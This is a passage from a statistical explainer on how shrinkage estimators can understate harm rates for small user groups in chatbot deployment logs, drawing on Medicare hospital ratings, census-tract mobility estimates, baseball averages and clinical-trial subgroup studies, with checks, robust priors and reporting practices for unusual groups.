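Medicare had also received complaints that shrinkage made every small hospital look average, and it asked a committee of statisticians for advice. Their report, *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* by Ash, Fienberg and colleagues (2011, revised January 2012), defended shrinkage. If a hospital treated two heart attack patients, its observed death rate could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, but its true rate was almost certainly between 5% and 25%. In one study, half of the hospitals had 15 or fewer Medicare heart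 attack patients in 2006, and a quarter had fewer than five.

The committee saw three ways to treat such a hospital. Medicare could leave its rate out, publish the raw rate with a warning, or shrink it towards either the national average or a target based on the hospital's characteristics. The committee made evaluating the last option a top priority and noted that this was standard practice in assessing other kinds of facilities. But it neither endorsed nor rejected volume as one of the characteristics, for three reasons:

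- Some small hospitals perform well, and it would be unfair to move them too far towards a target for all small hospitals.
- A hospital may have few patients because its past results were poor, so volume can be a consequence of quality as well as a cause. Volume from earlier years, or the number of beds, would cause less difficulty.
- Small hospitals may treat sicker patients in ways the records don't capture, so low volume could stand for a failure to adjust for illness.

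The committee also distinguished the target from the standard of comparison. Hospital Compare divided a hospital's predicted deaths by the number expected if an average hospital had treated the same patients. The committee wanted characteristics such as volume to affect only the prediction. If they also affected the expected number, Medicare would be comparing small hospitals with each other, which would again hide their shared problem. A safety team can likewise use age to predict teenagers' harm rate, but it shouldn't treat a high rate as acceptable because it is normal for teenagers.

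George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, tested the model on 377,615 heart attack cases, fitting it to two years of data and checking it against the next six months. They took the 20% of hospitals with the fewest Medicare heart attack patients, at most 23 each in three years. These hospitals had a total of 1,302 patients in the later data, and the researchers matched each patient with five similar patients at the largest hospitals. They needed to match patients because those at the small hospitals were older, averaging 84 instead of 78, and more often had conditions such as dementia.

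The table compares the share of patients who died with the predictions of Medicare's model and of a version in which the average hospital effect depends on volume:

| | Smallest hospitals | Matched patients at largest hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Actual deaths | 28.3% | 19.8% |
| Medicare's model | 23.1% | 21.6% |
| Model with volume | 28.4% | 20.7% |

The true gap was 8.5 percentage points, but Medicare's model predicted 1.5. At the small hospitals, it failed to predict about 68 of 369 deaths. The model adjusted for many patient characteristics, but shrinkage kept the small hospitals' effects close to the national mean, so it attributed nearly all of their extra deaths to older and sicker patients. The actual death rate of 28.3% was also above the range the committee had considered plausible for any single hospital, though the patients' age and illnesses explain part of that.

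The better target changed many hospitals' ratings. Medicare's model rated all 1,116 hospitals in the lowest quarter by volume as average. George and colleagues' most detailed model, which also included staffing and the ability to perform certain heart procedures, rated 906 of them as having high mortality.

They also objected to the ratio of predicted to expected deaths, because each hospital's ratio depends on its own mix of patients. They preferred to predict what share of all the country's patients would die if they all went to a given hospital. The ratio of actual to predicted harms adjusts for what a group talks about, but it has a similar weakness, because each group's ratio depends on its own mix of topics.

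George and colleagues did not claim that low volume causes deaths, and their matching could not account for differences missing from the records. The criticism of the model still holds because its predictions for small hospitals were too low, whether the cause was worse care or sicker patients.

### When group size predicts the rate

The hospitals are an example of a general problem. Standard empirical Bayes methods assume that the precision of a direct estimate, which depends mainly on group size, is unrelated to the true value. Jiafeng Chen shows what happens when this assumption is false in *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (2022).

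Chen's example is the Opportunity Atlas, which estimates how children from poor families in each US census tract fare as adults. One measure is the chance that a Black child from a fairly poor family reaches the top fifth of the income distribution. Tracts with many such families supply more data, but they also tend to be poorer and offer children worse prospects than tracts with few. Shrinking every estimate towards a common mean therefore makes the estimates for tracts with little data too low. The pattern remained after Chen adjusted for other tract characteristics.

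His method, called CLOSE, allows both the average true value and the spread around it to depend on the standard error σ:

1. A regression of the direct estimates on their standard errors gives m(σ), the average true value at each level of precision. The variance of the estimates around m(σ), minus the sampling variance σ², gives the variance of the true values, s²(σ).
2. The analyst subtracts m(σ) from each direct estimate and divides by s(σ), then fits a single prior to the results. This assumes that the distribution of true values has the same shape at every level of precision.
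3. Bayes' rule gives an estimate on the standardised scale, which the analyst converts back to the original one.

If the prior is normal, the result is the same weighted average as in the Fay-Herriot model, with m(σ) as the target and s²(σ) in place of V.

Chen tested CLOSE in simulations based on 15 measures from the Atlas. Standard shrinkage achieved an average of 70% of the greatest possible reduction in mean squared error compared with direct estimates, and as little as 40% for some measures. CLOSE achieved over 90% for all 15. Standard shrinkage was therefore more accurate than no shrinkage, even with the wrong target.

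For a few measures, the tracts with the highest standard shrinkage estimates had lower average mobility than the tracts with the highest direct estimates. If small groups tend to have higher rates, a safety team that uses shrinkage estimates to find the groups with the highest harm rates could likewise choose groups with lower rates, on average, than it would have chosen using direct estimates.

Small groups in deployment logs may well have higher harm rates than large ones. For example, people who write in a less common language supply fewer conversations, and the model has probably had less training in their language. Suppose groups of 500 conversations have an average true rate of 1.6 per 1,000, but the analyst shrinks their estimated rates towards 0.8 with b at 2,500. The estimates will average 0.93. An analyst who calculates the prior mean as total harms divided by total conversations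 is especially likely to shrink small groups towards too low a rate, because the largest groups dominate both totals.

For harm counts, the number of conversations is a better covariate than the standard error. Among groups of equal size, the estimated standard error rises with the number of harms, so a regression on the standard error would show a relationship even if group size and harm were unrelated.

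### The case for shrinking anyway

George and colleagues and Chen both still shrink their estimates, but towards better targets, and neither concluded that analysts should go back to direct estimates. A group of 500 conversations with a true rate of 4 harms per 1,000 has a 14% chance of recording no harms, which would make its direct estimate zero. The shrinkage estimate would then be 0.67 per 1,000, which is also far too low but at least doesn't imply that the group is safe.

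Leaving small groups out would hide them and remove the evidence that they have a problem in common. Silber and colleagues could find the excess deaths at small hospitals only because the data included those hospitals, and Ash and colleagues recommended keeping them for a similar reason. Data from one small hospital show little about that hospital, but data from many of them show a good deal about how outcomes vary.

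SureMap's shrinkage tends to make groups look more alike than they are, so Khodak and colleagues say it is extremely important to examine confidence intervals as well as the estimates. That is good advice when the prior is roughly right. But for a group whose harm rate is unlikely under the prior, the interval can be wrong too, as it was 95% of the time in the example above. The direction of the bias is more worrying because a company has an incentive to accept the more flattering estimate.

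Another objection is that judging a group by the records of others is unfair in principle. George and colleagues concede that a good small hospital may be unable to overcome its peers' poor results. Their model rated 906 hospitals as having high mortality, and most of these had too few patients to get that rating from their own records alone. They suggest publishing the uncertainty with each estimate and looking for characteristics that distinguish the better small hospitals. Both would help, but the estimate for a hospital with a handful of patients would still depend mainly on its peers' results.

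How much this matters depends on what people do with the estimates. Ash and colleagues describe a 1980s plan to correct the US census with a regression that smoothed estimates across areas. Critics objected to smoothing across state lines because the results could move seats in Congress from one state to another. Similar methods for estimating local poverty have caused little controversy, even though the government uses the results to distribute billions of dollars in school aid. If a company uses other teenagers' records to decide whether to examine Group B's conversations more closely, an estimate that is too high does B little harm. The company would need much better evidence from B itself before restricting what B's teenagers can do with the chatbot or declaring them safe.

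## Checks and safeguards for an unusual group

With 500 conversations, a group's own harm count rarely shows whether it differs from the groups whose data it borrows. An analyst can still test the assumptions behind this borrowing, mostly by combining evidence from many groups, and can choose methods that produce smaller errors when those assumptions are wrong. The calculations below again assume correct labels and independent conversations.

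### Testing whether traits combine as assumed

A regression without interactions assumes that being a teenager has the same effect in every language. To test this, an analyst can fit a second regression with extra terms for combinations of traits and check whether they improve the fit by more than chance would.

Herlihy and colleagues used F-tests to make comparisons of this kind on a sample of 5,000 hospital admissions. For three of their six measures, including accuracy, adding race, age and gender improved the fit of a regression that already included clinical facts such as earlier hospital visits. For the other three, including the share of returning patients the program missed, they detected no variation between groups. The confidence intervals for that share were very wide, so they concluded that the sample was too small to tell whether the program worked equally well for everyone.

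Those tests did not cover combinations of traits. Herlihy and colleagues tested combinations on altered hospital data with invented outcomes, so they knew the right answer. When only white middle-aged patients had a lower rate, the test detected the interaction (p = 0.002). When age and race had separate effects, it correctly found no significant interaction. But it also found a significant interaction (p < 0.001) when the outcome depended only on patients' number of diagnoses. A significant result therefore justifies a closer look but doesn't prove that a combination of traits matters.

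The interaction that the test detected was also very large, 5% against 32%. With harm counts, an analyst would compare two Poisson regressions in the same way, but the data would contain much less information. In the earlier example, the combination of age and language tripled Group B's predicted rate of 2.4 per 1,000. With b at 2,500, four harms in 500 conversations would be surprising at the 5% level, but a group with the tripled rate would record at least four only 48% of the time.

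### Predicting each group from the others

A more general check is to leave one group out, fit the prior to the rest, and calculate the probability of a count at least as high as that group's. The negative binomial formula gives this probability directly.

An analyst who doesn't leave the group out uses its data twice, to make the prediction and to test it. *Estimating Cross-validatory Predictive P-values with Integrated Importance Sampling for Disease Mapping Models* (2016) describes this flaw in ordinary posterior checks. Suppose a group of 500 conversations has three harms. Under the invented prior, the chance of three or more is 1.6%. If the analyst instead predicts a new count from the group's own posterior, which already includes the three harms, the chance is 6.5% and the group passes the check.

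The table gives the chance of recording at least a certain number of harms, for a predicted rate of 0.8 per 1,000:

| Conversations | Harms | If every group's rate is exactly 0.8 | If rates vary as in the invented prior | If this group's true rate is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 6.2% | 7.4% | 59% |
| 500 | 4 | 0.08% | 0.33% | 14% |
| 500 | 6 | 0.0004% | 0.013% | 1.7% |
| 1,500 | 2 | 34% | 32% | 98% |
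| 1,500 | 4 | 3.4% | 6.9% | 85% |
| 1,500 | 6 | 0.15% | 1.3% | 55% |

The fourth column is the right one for testing whether a group fits the prior, since the prior already allows for some variation in true rates. At the 5% level, a group of 500 conversations fails the check with three or more harms, and a group of 1,500 fails with five or more. Passing is weak evidence that a small group is ordinary. A group with a true rate of 4 per 1,000, five times the average, would fail 32% of the time with 500 conversations, 71% with 1,500, and 98% with 5,000.

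Checking many groups makes this worse. *Bayesian Checking of the Second Levels of Hierarchical Models* (2008) describes a related method by Marshall and Spiegelhalter, which measures the conflict between a group's own data and the prediction from the other groups. The paper warns that this produces one p-value per group. Among 100 ordinary groups of 500 conversations, one or two would fail at the 5% level by chance. Keeping the chance of any false alarm to at most 5% would mean failing a group only if it had six harms, and the check would then catch the group with a rate of 4 less than 2% of the time.

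*Comment* (2008), a response to that paper, points out that refitting the model without each group in turn also takes more computing. Shortcuts can approximate the result from a single fit, but *Small domain estimation of census coverage* (2022) found signs that its shortcut might be inaccurate, which it calls typical of flexible models when some groups have very few observations. The gamma-Poisson model is simple enough to refit a hundred times, so a safety team has little reason to use a shortcut.

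Checking several groups together is far more effective. Suppose three groups of 500 conversations each came through the same companionship app, and the analyst suspects that their users are more vulnerable. Under the invented prior, the three groups would record a combined total of four or more harms 4.8% of the time. If each has a true rate of 4 per 1,000, the total will reach four 85% of the time, although each group would fail its own check only 32% of the time. The analyst has to choose the groups before looking at their counts, because a search through many possible sets will find some with high totals. The analyst could choose them by size, language or product, and researchers used a check by size to find the excess deaths that Hospital Compare had missed.

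### Splitting the logs and changing the assumptions

An analyst can also test a method by hiding part of the data, as Efron and Morris did with the later part of the baseball season. With deployment logs, the analyst could fit the model to one month and predict the next, or fit it to half of the users and predict harms among the other half.

Splitting the data by month will show whether rates are stable, but a change in the AI model between months could make a good method look bad. Splitting by user avoids that problem. Splitting by conversation would not work well, because one heavy user could appear in both halves and make the direct estimates seem more reliable than they are. None of these splits can reveal a labelling error that affects both parts equally.

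Splitting is also a weak test for tiny groups. Suppose an analyst splits groups of 500 conversations in half and uses one half to predict the rate in the other. Under the invented prior, the average squared error, in harms per 1,000 squared, would be 6.40 for direct estimates, 3.52 for the pooled estimate and 3.49 for shrinkage. Nearly all of the error for the pooled and shrinkage estimates comes from chance in the half being predicted, so the test would show that direct estimates are poor but not whether shrinkage is better than giving every group the same rate. With 5,000 conversations per group, the figures would be 0.64, 0.64 and 0.48, and the advantage of shrinkage would be much easier to detect.

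An analyst should also repeat the analysis with other priors and covariates. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues, 2026) recommends this and gives an example from a trial of two lymphoma treatments. Overall, the rate of relapse or death on the new treatment was 0.66 times the rate on the old one. Among low-risk patients, who had only 40 relapses or deaths, the ratio was 1.17, which suggests harm. Six versions of the shrinkage model gave ratios from 0.68 to 0.89 for this group, all of which suggest benefit.

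All six versions shrink the low-risk group towards the other patients, so their agreement is less reassuring than it seems. If low-risk patients do respond differently, all six could be wrong in the same direction. Changing the covariates can be a stronger test. With the target for Group B at 2.4, varying b from 1,000 to 10,000 changes the group's estimate only from 2.93 to 2.48 per 1,000, whereas replacing that target with the overall average, as shown earlier, halves the estimate.

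### Limiting how far an estimate can move

Since checks will miss many unusual groups, an analyst may want an estimator that has smaller errors for them. Efron and Morris proposed a rule called limited translation, which moves each estimate towards the average as usual, but never more than a set distance from the group's own result.

In the baseball data, ordinary shrinkage moved Roberto Clemente's average by 1.56 standard deviations. Efron and Morris tried two limits, and the tighter one allowed a move of only 0.68. The looser limit raised his estimate from the .290 given by ordinary shrinkage to .334, and the tighter one to .351, both much closer to the .346 he went on to hit. In theory, the tighter limit reduces the largest expected squared error for any one player from 4.60 to 1.52 times that of the direct estimate, while keeping 80% of the overall gain from shrinkage.

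However, the rule cannot distinguish an exceptional player from an unlucky one. Thurman Munson recovered from a bad start, but the looser limit lowered his estimate from .244 to .233 and the tighter one lowered it to .218, which increased the largest error in the data set. Over all 18 players, the looser limit reduced the total error compared with ordinary shrinkage, but the tighter one increased it.

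Exceptional groups can also make shrinkage less useful for the others, because they increase the apparent variation between groups and so leave more noise in every group's estimate. *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022) notes that such groups significantly reduce the overall gain from James-Stein estimation.

### Priors that allow for exceptions

Heavy-tailed priors protect unusual groups in a different way, by making extreme true rates less improbable. Pericchi and Pérez (2025), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, compare a normal prior on the baseball data with two heavier-tailed ones. The double-exponential (Laplace) prior limits how far an estimate moves towards the average, much as Efron and Morris's rule does. With a Cauchy prior, which has even heavier tails, the pull towards the average eventually weakens as a player's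 result gets further from it.

The Cauchy prior raised Clemente's estimate from .290 to .314 and reduced the mean squared error over all players by 5%. Two more elaborate priors reduced the error by 7%, but one of them left Clemente's estimate at .291. A prior can therefore improve overall accuracy without giving an exceptional player much more protection, and 18 players are too few to show how often an analyst would get both benefits.

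*On Global-local Shrinkage Priors for Count Data* (Hamura, Irie and Sugasawa, 2019) adds a separate scale factor to each group's gamma prior. Most groups have a factor that allows strong shrinkage, but a group with a very high count can have a large factor and keep nearly all of its count. In crime data from the Tokyo area, two versions of this model detected hotspots that the gamma-Poisson model had missed. But the mathematical guarantee that high counts are preserved applies only as counts become very large, and two or three harms are far too few.

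A mixture prior shows how much protection is possible at low counts. Suppose 95% of groups follow the invented prior, and the other 5% follow a gamma distribution with shape 4 and a mean of 4 harms per 1,000 conversations. The table compares this mixture with the single gamma prior, and with a version of limited translation that lets an estimate move by at most one standard error, or 1.26 per 1,000. All figures are per 1,000, for groups of 500 conversations:

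| | Direct | Single gamma | Limited translation | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate with no harms | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Estimate with two harms | 4.00 | 1.33 | 2.74 | 1.78 |
| Estimate with four harms | 8.00 | 2.00 | 6.74 | 4.09 |
| Average estimate if the true rate is 4 | 4.00 | 1.33 | 3.07 | 2.06 |
| Typical error if the single gamma prior is right | 1.26 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

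Limited translation removes most of the bias for the unusual group, but it makes the typical error for ordinary groups about 50% larger. The pooled estimate, with a typical error of 0.57, would be more accurate for those groups. The mixture adds little error for ordinary groups, but it helps the unusual group much only when that group has about four recorded harms, which happens 14% of the time.

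The mixture's result also depends on the assumed share of high-rate groups. If the analyst assumes 1% instead of 5%, the estimate for a group with four harms falls from 4.09 to 2.81. The analyst cannot estimate that share reliably from a hundred small groups, so has to use judgment or data from larger groups.

The horseshoe is a popular heavy-tailed prior. Bhadra and Polson (2026), in *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation*, use it in the Fay-Herriot model, giving each area's departure from the regression its own variance. It is named for the shape of the prior distribution of the shrinkage weight, which has peaks at zero and one. Before seeing the data, the analyst therefore expects each area's estimate either to end up close to the regression prediction or to stay almost unchanged. An estimate ten standard errors from its prediction would move only about 0.2 standard errors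 towards it.

Bhadra and Polson tested the horseshoe on the Scottish lip cancer data. Smoothing over neighbouring districts predicted held-out districts better than the horseshoe did, as they expected for a disease whose risk changes gradually across the map. But the horseshoe's shrinkage weights identified districts with unusually high or low rates that smoothing had obscured. A safety team could take its estimates from the model that predicts best and use the horseshoe to list groups that may be exceptions.

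When a whole class of groups is unusual, adding a better covariate works better than using a heavier-tailed prior. If small groups have more harms than predicted, the analyst can add the logarithm of the number of conversations to the Poisson regression, so that estimates for small groups shrink towards the average for small groups. However, a group's size depends partly on how finely the analyst divides users, so it means little unless groups are defined comparably. Harm can also change a group's size, just as poor outcomes can change a hospital's patient volume, so the number of conversations from an earlier period is a safer covariate.

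### Simulated trials in which one subgroup did not benefit

Clinical trials provide a direct test of whether shrinkage hides an exception. Wolbers, Vázquez Rabuñal and colleagues (2024), in *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups*, simulated trials with 1,000 patients, of whom 247 relapsed or died. Ten traits divided the patients into 25 overlapping subgroups. In one scenario, the treatment worked in every subgroup except one, which contained 30% of the patients. The researchers ran 1,000 trials and recorded how often each method gave that subgroup the worst estimate:

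| Method | Correct subgroup |
|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 51% |
| Ridge | 20% |
| Lasso | 52% |
| Horseshoe | 65% |
| Model averaging | 66% |

Ridge regression penalizes the squared coefficients, which corresponds to a normal prior on them. Model averaging fits a separate model for each possible exception and gives more weight to the models that fit better. Shrinkage can help because, without it, one of the smaller subgroups will often look worst by chance.

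Ridge may have struggled to find exceptions because the researchers set its penalty by cross-validation, rather than because it uses a normal prior. In the same scenario in the 2026 comparison by Wolbers and colleagues, a full Bayesian model with a normal prior found the right subgroup 62% of the time, nearly as often as the horseshoe (65%).

In the 2026 study's first set of simulations, the main shrinkage methods found the right subgroup 63% to 67% of the time, compared with 51% without shrinkage. In a second set, with 500 patients and 15 subgroups, they succeeded 77% to 90% of the time, compared with 70%. Shrinkage also gave more reliable intervals for whichever subgroup looked worst. In the first set, those intervals contained the true effect 89% to 93% of the time, compared with 81% without shrinkage.

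The estimates for the subgroup that did not benefit were still biased. On average, shrinkage made a treatment with no effect in that subgroup appear to reduce relapses and deaths by about 9% to 21%. The 95% intervals contained the true effect as little as 73% of the time. Shrinkage was therefore more useful for choosing which subgroups to investigate than for estimating their treatment effects.

These subgroups also had far more data than a small group in deployment logs. The subgroup with no benefit probably had at least 75 relapses and deaths, whereas Group B has two harms. The simulations show that shrinkage need not hide an unusual group whose own data are reasonably informative, but they provide little evidence about groups with only a few harms.

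### Collecting more data

The most reliable safeguard is to collect more data from the group itself, so that its estimate borrows less from other groups. If Group B supplies 500 conversations a month, three months of logs would raise the weight on its own data from 17% to 38%, and ten months would raise it to 67%. But the company may update the model during that time, and the group's members change too, since some 15-year-olds turn 16. An analyst can give older conversations less weight, but to choose that weight, the analyst must also judge how similar the group's past is to its present.

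If the company labels only a sample of its logs, it can label more conversations from small groups. If Group B's 500 conversations are a 5% sample of 10,000, labelling all 10,000 would give B's own data 80% of the weight in its estimate, with no need to wait for more conversations. The analyst would then have to give B's conversations less weight when calculating the overall rate, because B would be overrepresented. Extra labels do not remove false alarms, and they add less information when the conversations come from the same few users. Reading more of a small group's chats also intrudes more on its members' privacy, especially when they are children.

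Tests aimed at the group can produce evidence much faster than the logs. In the earlier example of four steps to a recorded harm, the model answered risky questions badly 10% of the time for the typical group and 20% of the time for Group D. An analyst could write 200 risky questions in Group D's language and style and have reviewers grade the answers. They would find about 40 bad answers at Group D's failure rate, compared with about 20 at the typical rate, and the test would detect that difference about 99% of the time. The logs would contain only about two recorded harms in 500 Group D conversations.

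Such a test measures only one of the four steps. It would detect the doubled failure rate in Group D, but not that the group's users raise risky subjects more often or are more easily harmed. It would detect nothing unusual about Group E, whose users are more vulnerable and whose harms the classifier often misses. The test questions also have to resemble what the group asks, which is hard to ensure without reading its conversations or consulting its members. The failure rate from the test could serve as a covariate in the regression, so that Group D's estimate shrinks towards those of groups for which the model makes similar mistakes.

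### Reporting a shrunken rate

Wolbers and colleagues recommend showing shrunken estimates beside the standard ones in reports of clinical trials. The same practice would suit harm rates, with enough detail for a reader to see where each estimate comes from. For Group B, with a target of 2.4 and b at 2,500, the entry might look like this:

| Item | Group B |
|---|---|
| Harms and conversations | 2 in 500 |
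| Direct estimate per 1,000, with 95% interval | 4.0 (0.48 to 14.4) |
| Shrinkage estimate per 1,000, with 95% interval | 2.67 (1.15 to 4.81) |
| Weight on the group's own data | 17% |
| Main sources of the rest | Other users aged 13 to 15; other Spanish speakers |
| Estimate if the target is the average for all users | 1.33 |

The weight shows that 2.67 is mainly a prediction for Spanish-speaking teenagers in general, adjusted slightly for what happened in this group. A company shouldn't present it as a measurement of Group B. People who know the group can check the list of sources and object, for example, that most of the other Spanish speakers are adults who use a different product. The list is more useful if it also shows how much the estimate changes when the analyst removes each source.

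Other researchers need the direct count to combine results. If they treated B's estimate of 1.33 as raw data and shrank it again under the invented prior, they would get 0.89, because the estimate would have moved towards the average twice. The number of users also belongs beside the count.

To protect privacy, a public report may have to replace a small count with a range, such as "fewer than five harms", but the team deciding whether to investigate the group should still see the exact figures.
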